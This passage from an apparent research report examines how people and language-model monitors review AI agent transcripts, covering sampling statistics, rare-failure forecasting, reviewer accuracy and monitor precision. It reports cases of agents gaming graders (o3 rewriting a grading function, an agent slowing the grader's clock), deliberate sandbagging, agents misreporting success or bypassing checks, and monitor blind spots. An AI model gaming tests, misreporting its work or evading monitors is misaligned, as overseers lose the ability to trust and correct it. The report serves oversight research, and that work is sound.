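The effective sample size is the number of transcripts divided by the design effect. It is the number of independent transcripts that would be about as informative. It equals the full number of transcripts when *r* is 0, and the number of tasks when *r* is 1, because all runs of a task then turn out the same way. In the example, *r* is about 0.1, so reading 100 runs per task gives a design effect of nearly 11, and the 3,000 transcripts are about as informative as 280 independent ones. The design effect is meant for estimating proportions, so it is only approximate for the chance of seeing a rare event, but here it gives 24%, close to the true 26%.

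Stevenson works through a survey of donated cooking stoves in which researchers visit all 75 households in each selected village. A correlation of 0.2 within villages gives a design effect of 15.8. The researchers therefore need 96 villages, or about 7,200 households, whereas about 450 households would be enough if they were chosen independently.

UK AISI's 6,390 cybersecurity transcripts came from only 71 challenges, with 90 runs of each. If a failure had a correlation of 0.2 between runs of the same challenge, those transcripts would be worth about 340 independent ones. If reviewers read them all and found no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate for new challenges of the same kind would be about 0.9%, compared with 0.05% if the runs were independent. The value of 0.2 is a guess. Stevenson reports typical correlations of 0 to 0.05 for non-communicable diseases and says that values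 above 0.4 are uncommon, but those figures come from epidemiology, and runs of one model on the same task may be more alike than animals in the same herd.

None of this changes the figure of 55,000 for finding one of the six runs. A reviewer who draws transcripts at random from a complete list only needs to know how many on the list contain the failure. The correlation matters when a reviewer picks tasks first and then reads several runs of each, or wants to draw conclusions about tasks that aren't on the list.

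### Conditions the sample didn't include

A sample supports conclusions only about the kinds of runs it could have included. Suppose 2% of an agent's future runs will have internet access, and none of the sampled runs had it. The 3,000 clean transcripts put an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate in the other 98% of runs. The agent could fail in every run with internet access and the sample would not show it, so the upper bound on the overall rate is about 2.1%. Reading more transcripts of runs without internet access could lower that bound toward 2%, but not below it.

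The same reasoning applies to conditions that appear in only a few of the transcripts. According to the drug-safety guide, the rule of three also works for subgroups of patients, such as an age group. If only 60 of the 3,000 clean transcripts involved internet access, the upper bound on the failure rate for runs with internet access is 3/60, or 5%.

Even the list that people sample from may be incomplete. Anthropic first searched 141,000 transcripts, which were meant to cover every security test in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic had overlooked a batch that contained the fourth incident, so reading all 141,000 without error would not have found that incident.

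Anthropic also acknowledges that its pre-release testing gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The tests had never included a security exercise that had no solution within the permitted scope and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real.

Sampling from real use reduces this problem. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations with an existing model, removing the model's last reply and having a new model write a replacement. Automated checkers then search the new replies for misbehaviour. The accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, divides coverage into a sample-size problem, which corresponds to the share of transcripts read, and an auditing problem, which corresponds to the detection rate.

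OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations in this way. It predicted how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur, and its predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst by roughly ten times as much. It also simulated coding agents, using records of 120,000 internal runs and a language model that imitated the tools. But users may behave differently once a more capable model is available, and past conversations can't show how.

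OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million conversations.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

If a failure has never appeared in the sample, the rule of three gives only an upper limit on how common it could be, because a yes or no for each transcript doesn't show how close the run came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) replace the yes or no with a probability of failure.

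The method starts with a set of queries, such as 1,000 attempts to get dangerous chemical instructions from a model. For each query, the researchers measure the elicitation probability, which is the probability that a response contains the instructions. They can do this by sampling many responses or by calculating the probability that the model assigns to a particular text. A query that appears not to produce the instructions may still produce them once in 10,000 tries.

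The researchers convert each elicitation probability *q* into a score, −log(−log *q*), and take the ten highest scores. They plot each of these against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, the points should lie close to a straight line under fairly general conditions. The researchers extend this line to forecast the highest score in a much larger set of queries.

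As an invented example, suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−6, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has one of 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third. A straight line means that it shrinks by a third with every further tenfold increase in queries, to about −2.7 at 10,000 and −1.8 at 100,000. The forecast elicitation probability for the most dangerous of 100,000 queries is therefore about 1.7%, although the highest among the 1,000 tested queries was only 0.01%.

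Jones and colleagues tested this on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using up to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they went from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error across the main tests was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were very large. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The researchers also forecast how often models would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, with an average error of 0.05 in the probability.

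Those results depend on the test queries and later queries coming from the same source. Jones and colleagues state this assumption but did not study what happens when it fails. They also caution that ten scores are few to base a forecast on, and that their largest extrapolation covered three orders of magnitude, far less than the gap between a typical test set and billions of queries.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) explain in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the forecast is reliable only if the line stays straight far beyond the tested range and the test set includes the kinds of input that will later produce the highest scores. In their example, one kind of prompt that makes a model misbehave turns up once in a hundred million prompts. A million test prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion prompts in use will contain about a hundred. The line then describes only the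 ordinary prompts, so the forecast can be far too low even though both sets came from the same source.

Schwarzer and Niekum took real user prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one case, which they chose because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60. Jones and colleagues' forecasts more often erred on the high side. This may be because they generated all the queries about a given substance from a single instruction to a model, which made the queries less varied than real prompts.

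As a remedy, Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model so that its worst scores fall closer to the line. In two artificial settings, one with a secret password and one with an agent navigating a grid with traps, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of about 60 and 14. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced it by a factor of 3.2. The training needs a safeguard, because a model can also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. When they trained without one, the forecast improved but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from 0.11 to more than 0.5. The largest model they retrained had 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

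*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a more favourable result. It used 30% of 7,725 harmful requests to reliably forecast the worst risk among the other 70%. But the set consisted of 309 requests, each in 25 paraphrases. A random split puts versions of nearly every request on both sides, so the test couldn't show how well the method works on new kinds of request.

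Another approach avoids extrapolation by searching for rare cases directly while tracking how rare they are. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate prompts at random and keep the fraction that produces the most extreme responses. They then vary those prompts, keep the most extreme fraction again, and repeat. If they keep a tenth each time, three rounds reach behaviour with a probability of one in a thousand. They needed as few as 200 responses to estimate the chance that a model would produce extremely long output. However, the prompts are strings of tokens built from random numbers, and Eshra and colleagues say the results should not be read as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

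All these methods are hard to apply to long-horizon agents. To measure elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling, Jones and colleagues collected at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a keyword. A million samples are affordable when each is a short reply, but not when each is a day-long run, and few agent failures can be detected by a keyword search. A person who reads one transcript of each task and finds no failure can't tell whether the agent would fail on that task once in ten runs or once in a million.

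## How fast, how accurately and at what cost do people read transcripts?

Adults read English non-fiction at about 240 words a minute, according to Marc Brysbaert's review of 190 studies, *How Many Words Do We Read per Minute?* (2019). At three-quarters of a word per token, a million-token transcript holds about 750,000 words, and reading it once takes 52 hours. One investigation of the agent failures of 2026 covered about 1,300 transcripts. Assuming each was two million tokens long, one person would need 135,000 hours to read them all, or about 68 years at 2,000 working hours a year.

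The cost depends on who reads the transcripts. In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), annotators with software engineering experience earned $12.66 per transcript. Each transcript took 30 to 40 minutes, which works out to $19 to $25 an hour. A specialist who can judge a hacking attempt would cost more, and the last column below uses an assumed rate of $150 an hour.

| Reading every word once | Hours | At $19–25 an hour | At $150 an hour |
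|---|---|---|---|
| One transcript of a million tokens | 52 | $1,000–1,300 | $7,800 |
| 1,300 transcripts of two million tokens | 135,000 | $2.6–3.4 million | $20 million |

These figures apply only if the reader gives every word equal time, which no reviewer does. The 148 transcripts in *TRAIL* came from agents that answered research questions or fixed software bugs. The raw files averaged about 287,000 tokens for the research runs and 617,000 for the bug fixes. Reading every word of an average transcript would have taken 15 hours for a research run and 32 hours for a bug fix, but the annotators took 30 and 40 minutes.

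The annotators could work 30 to 48 times faster partly because a raw file of this kind usually records the whole input of every model call, so the same early messages appear many times. A person needs to read them only once. At the annotators' pace, reading the 1,300 transcripts would take 2,800 to 4,500 hours, or roughly two working years, and cost between $50,000 and $115,000 at their pay rates. These estimates depend on very long transcripts being as repetitive as the ones in *TRAIL*.

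Checking the labels took longer than annotating the transcripts. Machine-learning researchers checked them in four rounds of about 20 minutes each, which brought the total to nearly two hours per transcript. With that much checking, the 1,300 transcripts would take four to eight working years.

Reviewers can skip repeated text without missing anything, but they understand less of new text when they skim it. In *So Much to Read, So Little Time*, a review of the science of reading, Rayner and colleagues (2016) concluded that people can't read much faster than normal without understanding less, although skimming is adequate when they only need the gist. A skimmer could easily miss a detail such as the single command that deleted the invoice archive.

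Search tools save far more time. If a tool picks out 20,000 tokens from a million, a person can read them in about an hour. But the reader can recognise a failure only if the tool has selected the passage that shows it.

### Do careful readers agree?

For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three experts diagnosed 184 failed runs by multi-agent systems, in which several agents share a task. For each run, they named the agent responsible and the step where it made the decisive error. The work took them 84 hours, or just under half an hour per run. This included time spent checking facts outside the log, such as visiting a website to see whether it had the information an agent had failed to find.

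The experts marked 15% to 30% of their answers as uncertain. Often several agents had made mistakes, and the experts had to decide which one had caused the task to fail. They settled the uncertain cases by discussion. The team included only 30 questions from one of the two test sets for the system with the longest logs, because those logs were so hard to annotate. This left some long runs out of the sample.

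Raw agreement can flatter readers when failures are rare. If two people each flag a random 5% of transcripts without reading any, they will agree on about 90% of them, because both leave most transcripts unflagged. Researchers therefore often report kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the level of agreement expected by chance. Cohen's kappa is used for two readers and Fleiss' kappa for three or more.

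*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed figures. Three annotators with software backgrounds independently read each of 536 failed runs. They chose the earliest step where someone could have corrected the error and said which of four problems appeared there: breaking a rule of the task, repeating steps without progress, leaving a technical problem unresolved, or acting against the agent's own plan.

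| What the three annotators decided | All three agreed | Fleiss' κ |
|---|---|---|
| The type of step, such as a tool call | 91% | 0.81 |
| The main problem | 86% | 0.62 |
| The exact step | 74% | – |
| Whether progress had stalled | 69% | 0.37 |
| The full set of problems | 52% | 0.57 |
| All of these together | 39% | – |

The annotators were fairly good at finding where a run went wrong but much less consistent about what had gone wrong. A fourth annotator then read each run and the other three's notes, and decided the final labels. This person added 123 labels that none of the three had given and removed 69 others, including 16 that all three had agreed on.

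Most of the additions, 86 of them, were cases of stalled progress. The final dataset has 288 such cases, so if the fourth reader was right, three careful readers had together missed 30% of them. The definition was part of the problem. An agent that retries a failed command once for a good reason hasn't stalled, so the reader has to judge when the agent had enough evidence that its plan wouldn't work.

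Luan and colleagues adapted their categories from the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy of 2025, a list of 14 failure modes. Its developers used six expert annotators and runs on more than 200 tasks, and refined the taxonomy through repeated studies of agreement, reaching a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. This is good evidence that people can learn to apply a shared definition, but it provides little evidence of how they would handle a failure that isn't on the list.

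Agreement in other agent studies varies with the question:

- In *CodeTracer* (2026), annotators reached a kappa of 0.73 on the step where a coding run went wrong. They had the correct solution in front of them, could check doubtful cases in the original software environment, and each read every agent's attempt at the same task.
- In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), the annotators' labels overlapped by 0.82 for broad types of failure and 0.73 for narrower ones. The measure used is the number of labels that both people gave, divided by the number that either gave.
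- In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts had a kappa of only 0.40 on whether cooperating agents had properly grounded the information they shared.

Judging whether an agent succeeded is easier. For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had six experts review 1,302 runs by web-browsing agents. A second expert also reviewed the runs of one agent on one set of tasks, and the two experts agreed about success 89.3% of the time. The experts also looked for side effects, such as buying products the user had not asked for. That is closer to what a safety reviewer looks for, but the 89.3% figure doesn't include agreement about side effects.

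Some disagreement between reviewers isn't error. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) kept its three experts' separate answers on the grounds that people can reasonably disagree about how the agents should have proceeded, and so about which step ruined the run. That argument works for causes but less well for plain facts, such as whether an agent deleted a folder. UK AISI advises that a single annotator can check questions with an objective answer.

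The danger with plain facts is that the reader never notices them. *MASIF* (2026) offers some evidence of this. Two people independently audited 45 runs whose failures a language model had already labelled, and together they found 21 more. Only five of the 21 were on both people's lists, so each person found 13 on average and caught about 38% of what the other did. The model had missed these failures, so they were probably harder to see than most, and 21 is a small number.

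Published labels can contain mistakes even after several rounds of checking. The reviewers of *TRAIL* revised 5% to 6% of the steps they checked, which Deshpande and colleagues interpreted as high agreement. But only 29% of all steps contained an error, so the reviewers made about one revision for every five faulty steps. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) reported that the *TRAIL* annotators were inconsistent about where they marked related errors, and that some of their explanations contradicted the text they had marked.

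Most of these readers also knew there was something to find. The two studies of multi-agent systems in which readers had to identify the decisive step used only failed runs, and the *TRAIL* annotators found errors in 144 of 148 transcripts. The figures therefore describe how well people diagnose a failure, whereas someone who reads a random sample for rare incidents has to notice one after hundreds of transcripts without any.

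### Searching for something that is rarely there

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed volunteers cluttered pictures of overlapping objects, similar to X-rays of luggage, and asked whether each contained a tool. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. The pictures were no harder when tools were rare, but volunteers who rarely found one gave up sooner.

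Fleck and Mitroff (2007) objected, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, that many of these misses were response errors, made because people had fallen into a rhythm of answering "no". When people could take back an answer, the effect mostly disappeared. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) repeated the test with more difficult images and found that people still missed many rare targets when they could correct themselves.

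Reviewers spend minutes or hours on a transcript, not the seconds they would spend on a picture, so they are unlikely to miss a deletion through a slip of the hand. They are more likely to miss one by giving up early, because anyone who reviews a long transcript must decide when they have seen enough.

The effect also occurs with text. In *Hacking the Human* (2018), Sawyer and Hancock had volunteers handle 300 email exchanges as simulated office work. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages, depending on the volunteer, and were significantly more likely to succeed in the 1% group. The messages were far shorter than a transcript, though, and the volunteers had other work besides looking for attacks.

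Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a session where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%.

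This matters for the sampling calculations, which assume that a reviewer's detection rate is fixed. Suppose a team tests its reviewers on a set in which half the transcripts contain a failure, and they detect 88% of the failures. The team will conclude that it needs to review about 3,400 transcripts without finding a failure to rule out a prevalence of 0.1%. If the reviewers detect only 70% of failures in ordinary work, it needs about 4,300. The gap could be larger for transcripts, because 0.1% is a tenth of the lowest prevalence Wolfe and colleagues tested.

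Fatigue is a separate problem, which psychologists have studied since the Second World War as a loss of vigilance. In Norman Mackworth's 1948 experiments, observers spent two hours watching a pointer that moved around a blank dial in even steps and occasionally made a double jump. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour, 26% in the second, and slightly more after that.

Unlike Mackworth's observers, a person reading a finished transcript can take breaks and go back to check something they half noticed. Mackworth's result applies more directly to an engineer who watches a running agent and approves its commands one by one. For review after the fact, it is a reason to keep sessions short, but it can't be used to estimate the detection rate.

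### Lawyers and large collections of documents

Law firms have faced a closer version of this problem for decades. In a large lawsuit, each side must find every relevant document among thousands or millions, and researchers have measured how many relevant ones reviewers miss.

Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, studied lawyers preparing to defend a case with about 40,000 documents, or 350,000 pages. The lawyers said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents for each question, and kept refining their keyword searches until they believed they had them. Blair and Maron then sampled documents the searches had not returned, and found that the lawyers had retrieved, on average, only 20% of all the relevant documents. The lawyers had searched for words such as "accident", but some of the people involved had written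 "event" or "unfortunate situation" instead.

About 79% of the documents the lawyers retrieved were relevant, so they were good judges of what they saw. They missed other relevant documents because they couldn't predict other people's wording, and, worse, they had no way to tell that they were missing them. The researchers who searched Cybench transcripts for "dangerous" and "sorry" had the same difficulty finding refusals. A modern search tool based on a language model can match meaning as well as words, so the 20% figure is out of date as a forecast, but sampling what a search left out, which is how the gap was found, is still a valid method.

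People who read every document still miss relevant ones and mark irrelevant ones as relevant. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) analysed a public exercise based on emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. Law students and professional reviewers judged documents one at a time for relevance to five legal requests. On average, they recognised 59% of the relevant documents, with a range of 25% to 80%, and only 32% of the documents they marked as relevant were.

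Two teams that combined software with selective human reading found 77% of the relevant documents, with a precision of 85%, while people looked at about 2% of the collection. The difference in precision was statistically significant, but the difference in the share found was not. The teams had the advantage of being able to consult the senior lawyer who decided what was relevant, while the reviewers had only written instructions.

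The 59% is probably the best available guide to how much a hired reader notices in ordinary text, and it's close to the 60% assumed in the sampling examples. The rate for transcripts could be higher or lower. Almost anyone would notice a model that apologises and refuses for 800 messages. But a reader can usually judge an email's relevance from the email alone, while recognising an agent's error may require comparing two passages hundreds of steps apart.

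### Dismissing a correct flag

Because searching transcripts is difficult, a monitor can do it and people can check only what it flags. Reviewers can still reject a real failure that the monitor has flagged.

Anthropic trains models in environments, which are tasks with tools and an automatic grader, where a model practises and earns rewards. If the grader has a loophole, the model can learn to cheat. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an automated review that flagged suspicious environments and passed them to people for a decision. By the spring of 2026, the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and faults were accumulating faster than staff could remove or repair them.

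In April, Anthropic froze changes to these environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems that included reward hacking and broken tasks. Even so, it found cases in which human reviewers had dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

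Anthropic doesn't say how many of these dismissals there were, so they don't establish an error rate, and judging a training environment differs somewhat from judging a transcript. They do show that people can wrongly dismiss failures that a monitor has already found. If the monitor flags 90% of failures and people uphold 80% of those correct flags, the process catches 72% of all failures.

False alarms may make reviewers more likely to dismiss flags. When three out of four flags are wrong, as in the earlier example of deletions, a reviewer who dismisses everything is right most of the time. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and expects to make its flags more precise. More precise flags could improve reviewers' judgement as well as save time, since people are less likely to miss real cases when those cases are more common.

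### Training, second readers and planted failures

The error rates above aren't fixed. Supporters of human review can argue that most of these readers worked alone, with poor tools and little feedback, and that each of those conditions can change.

Training can help annotators understand definitions. Luan and colleagues had theirs practise on labelled examples first. A short test can also screen out people who haven't understood the task. In *Self-Regression-Test* (2026), three of 21 software-engineering students failed a five-question quiz on the difference between two runs giving the same answer and two runs doing the same thing, although all three had used agents before.

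Training is less effective against the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), and most failed. But people missed fewer targets in the ordinary search after the researchers interrupted it with short bursts of practice in which targets were common and people learned immediately whether they were right.

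The equivalent for transcripts is to plant known failures. A supervisor could copy the transcript of a harmless run, insert an unauthorised deletion, and mix the copy into a reviewer's normal pile. Airports do something similar when they add images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Planted cases keep reviewers alert and measure their detection rate. The measured rate will be too high if the planted failures are cruder than real ones, or so frequent that reviewers come to expect them.

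A second reader also catches failures that the first missed. In *MASIF*, one person found 13 extra failures on average and two people together found 21, about 60% more for twice the work. But several readers can miss the same failures. In Luan and colleagues' study, all three annotators overlooked the same 86 cases of stalled progress.

The gain also depends on readers judging independently, which time-saving methods can undermine. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how government bodies from several countries tested agents for fraud and leaks of private information. Human annotators could consult two language models' verdicts while judging the runs, and the exercise then measured how often people and models disagreed. A person who has seen a model's answer may adopt it when in doubt, so a low rate of disagreement would not prove that the model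 was accurate.

*Annotrace* (2026), a program for labelling agent runs step by step, similarly lets a language model answer the annotator's questions in advance, and the person then works from its answers. This is a sensible way to get through more transcripts but a poor way to find out what the model overlooks. A team could do both by hiding the model's answers for a random share of the runs.

### Tools that help people read

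Docent, a system made by Transluce, uses language models to search a collection of transcripts and answer questions about it. In a set of hacking exercises called InterCode, it revealed that agents kept calling software packages that weren't installed. Adding the packages raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6% to 78%. A search of many transcripts should reveal a repeated fault like this one, but the result doesn't show how often Docent's users would find a failure that happened only once.

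*Transect* (2026) presents a tool that arranges long runs on a timeline. It labels what the agent was doing in each turn, shows notable events and the number of tokens used, and links to the original text. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* runs keyword and language-model searches over thousands of transcripts and lets users compare the results with human labels. *Atlas* (2026) describes a map of a research agent's decisions that shows which directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out. Such a map could save a lot of reading, since the agent runs in the paper's user study lasted 84 minutes on average and contained about 170 notes, sources and other items.

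Small experiments suggest that better displays help people answer questions about a run. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight participants looked up facts such as which files an agent had produced and how it had spent its time. They answered 93% of the questions correctly with the new display and 80% with the alternative. They were also faster with the new display, by about a minute on questions about time and files.

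In *Self-Regression-Test*, 18 students judged changes to an agent's skills. When they were given the records of three runs, they took a median of 83 seconds per judgement and had a kappa of 0.46. When they were given the results of automatically generated tests instead, they took 61 seconds and the kappa rose to 0.61. The raw transcripts were less useful here, but the tests addressed the exact question the students had to answer. Somebody looking for an unknown kind of failure has no such test.

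Noticing an error is harder than looking up a fact. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. Participants missed small errors that had large effects when they used the existing display, which listed every step along with summaries. The researchers then designed a display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate.

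Reviewers who finish sooner can read more transcripts, but extra confidence without extra accuracy is risky because it makes them less likely to ask for a second opinion. To learn whether a tool raises the detection rate, a team would have to test it on transcripts of realistic length, with known failures at a realistic prevalence.

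## How well do automated monitors do the same work?

A language-model monitor begins with a prompt that describes the behaviour to look for. A program sends the prompt and a transcript to a model, which returns a score, often from 0 to 10, and usually a short reason. The program flags the transcript if the score reaches a threshold.

For the invoice run, a monitor might be asked whether the agent destroyed data it had no permission to touch. A good monitor would connect the delete command with the rule about the archive and return a 9 or 10. It might give a 4 to a run in which the agent cleared its own temporary files. A threshold of 7 would flag only the run with the deleted archive, while a threshold of 3 would flag both. Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false positive rate, so either rate is hard to interpret without the other.

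A transcript must be split if it is too long for a model to handle at once. METR divides transcripts into chunks and repeats the first five messages of the run in each one. Every chunk then includes the start of the task, which should be enough for a monitor to recognise the deleted archive. The monitor can still miss a wrong price and the plan built on it if they fall in different chunks.

Splitting also makes false alarms more likely on longer transcripts. Suppose the monitor flags a transcript whenever any chunk gets a high score, and each harmless chunk has a 0.5% chance of getting one by mistake. The monitor would wrongly flag about 5% of harmless transcripts with ten chunks and 39% of those with a hundred. A false positive rate measured on short runs may therefore be far too low for runs that last for days.

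In practice, measuring either rate requires transcripts that people have labelled, so mistakes in the labels distort the results. For example, people might find only 80 of the 100 failures in a set of transcripts. A monitor that catches 72 of those 80 and none of the other 20 has a real detection rate of 72%, but the test gives 90%. If another monitor caught some of the 20 that people missed, the test would count those catches as false alarms.

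### METR's labelled transcripts

In October 2025 METR published MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), a dataset it had built to check its own monitors. MALT contains 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of them, of which 1,014 were harmless and 1,676 showed some behaviour that could distort an evaluation, mostly forms of reward hacking or sandbagging. METR presumed that the other 8,229 were harmless and estimated that 6% of those labels, or about 490, are wrong.

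That error rate is larger than the false positive rates METR wanted to measure. On the unreviewed transcripts, even a perfect monitor would have appeared to raise false alarms 6% of the time. METR therefore tested its monitors only on the reviewed ones.

METR first calculated how often a monitor scores a randomly chosen failure higher than a randomly chosen harmless run. On this measure, called AUROC, guessing would produce 0.5. The best monitors reached 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. METR also set the threshold so that the monitors flagged 5% of harmless runs, about as many false alarms as its staff could check during an evaluation. At that threshold, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

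Both figures depend on where the examples came from. MALT has only 103 natural examples of reward hacking, so a measured rate of 87% has a margin of error of roughly seven percentage points either way. METR found these runs by investigating odd scores, searching for keywords and using some automated classification. People then confirmed each one. The test leaves out any reward hacking that those methods missed, which is probably also harder for a monitor to notice.

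The sandbagging examples are mostly artificial. METR found no natural cases of most types, including the most severe, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform or sabotage its tasks. The model kept mentioning these instructions in its reasoning, so METR had another model edit the mentions out. The sandbagging is still obvious in many of the transcripts. In one, the model writes in its reasoning that it wants to be a weaker model and lists the errors it will make.

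METR warns that real sandbagging might be impossible to recognise in a single transcript, and that finding it could require comparing a model's results across many tasks. METR also considers strong performance on MALT neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting real risks.

The monitors also missed some obvious cases. One agent had to make a program run faster. It altered the grader's clock so time appeared to pass a thousand times more slowly. A comment in its code described the trick. A monitor based on OpenAI's o4-mini scored the run 0 and wrote that the agent had not interfered with any timers. METR thinks better prompts and stronger models would prevent many such errors.

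A less visible problem is that the monitors rarely gave scores other than 0 or 10. If nearly every transcript gets one of those two scores, thresholds of 3 and 7 flag almost the same ones, so the people running the monitor can't reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, even if they would accept missing a few more failures.

### Newer models on the same transcripts

A year later, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated the test in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, keeping their prompt as close as possible to METR's. As monitors, they used GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had also used, and the newer GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a 5% false positive rate, the strongest monitors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging.

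Some of the reward hacking was blatant. OpenAI's o3 was asked to build a system that solved a programming problem. It rewrote the function that graded its work so that every answer would pass, and explained this in its chain of thought. All the monitors flagged this case, but they missed some subtler ones.

OpenTools' news summary *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* gives more detailed figures, with a GPT-5 detection rate of 98% for reward hacking and a range of 71% to 81% for sandbagging. GPT-5 was also METR's best monitor, with a detection rate of at most 87%, so a better model can't explain the improvement on reward hacking. The two tests may have used different transcripts, since METR publicly released only 7,179 of the 10,919. A year of progress in AI did little to improve sandbagging detection, where METR's best result was 78%. The prompt was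 the same, and some of the artificial sandbagging may leave too little evidence for any reader to detect it.

Two of the models that Hall and Thompson wanted to test, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that changing the prompt would have solved this, but they left it unchanged to keep the comparison fair. Monitoring software needs to handle refusals, because if it records a missing score as "no flag", switching to a newer model could turn off the monitoring without anyone noticing.

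### When failures are rare

OpenTools also reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 correct ones. A monitor with a 98% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate would produce that ratio if about 3% of transcripts contained a failure.

Some failures are that common. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 sessions in which coding agents worked for real users. About 2% contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent bypassing the checks on its work. One agent reported that it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one it couldn't convert. Others added code to a project without permission or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it.

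The failures that worry people most are much rarer, and precision falls along with prevalence. Let *p* be the prevalence, *d* the monitor's detection rate and *a* its false positive rate. Out of *N* transcripts, the monitor correctly flags *pdN* and wrongly flags (1 − *p*)*aN*, so

precision = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*a*)

If 0.1% of 100,000 transcripts contain a failure, there are 100 failures and 99,900 harmless runs. A monitor with a 90% detection rate catches 90 of the failures. If its false positive rate is 5%, it also flags 4,995 harmless runs, so fewer than 2% of its 5,085 flags are correct.

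| Prevalence | False positive rate | Real catches | False alarms | Flags per real catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 1,800 | 4,900 | 4 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 90 | 4,995 | 57 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 90 | 999 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 2 |
| 0.01% | 5% | 9 | 5,000 | 557 |

The monitor still makes the failure much easier to find. One in 57 flagged transcripts contains it, compared with one in 1,000 in a random sample. A reviewer who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one case needs to read about 170 flagged transcripts or 3,000 randomly sampled ones.

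Confirming all 90 catches is much harder. At half an hour per transcript, checking the 5,085 flags takes about 2,500 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work and 28 hours for every real failure. The monitor's stated reason for a flag may shorten the job by pointing readers to a passage. But real failures are rare among the flags, and radiologists missed 30% of cancers when cancers were rare. If the readers wrongly dismiss the same share of the 90 correct flags, they will confirm 63 of the original 100 failures.

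A stricter monitor would help, but for half its flags to be correct at this prevalence, it would need a false positive rate of about 0.09% while keeping its detection rate at 90%, which raising the threshold would normally lower. Few datasets are large enough to confirm such a low false positive rate. MALT has 1,014 human-reviewed harmless transcripts, and by the rule of three, a monitor that flagged none of them could still have a false positive rate as high as 0.3%.

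A second monitor could also check the flags. If it also catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of harmless runs, and its errors are independent of the first monitor's, it reduces the 5,085 flags to about 331, of which 81 are real. People could read those in about 165 hours. Far more flags remain if the two monitors make the same mistakes. For example, if the second also flags half of the first one's false alarms, about 2,500 of them remain.

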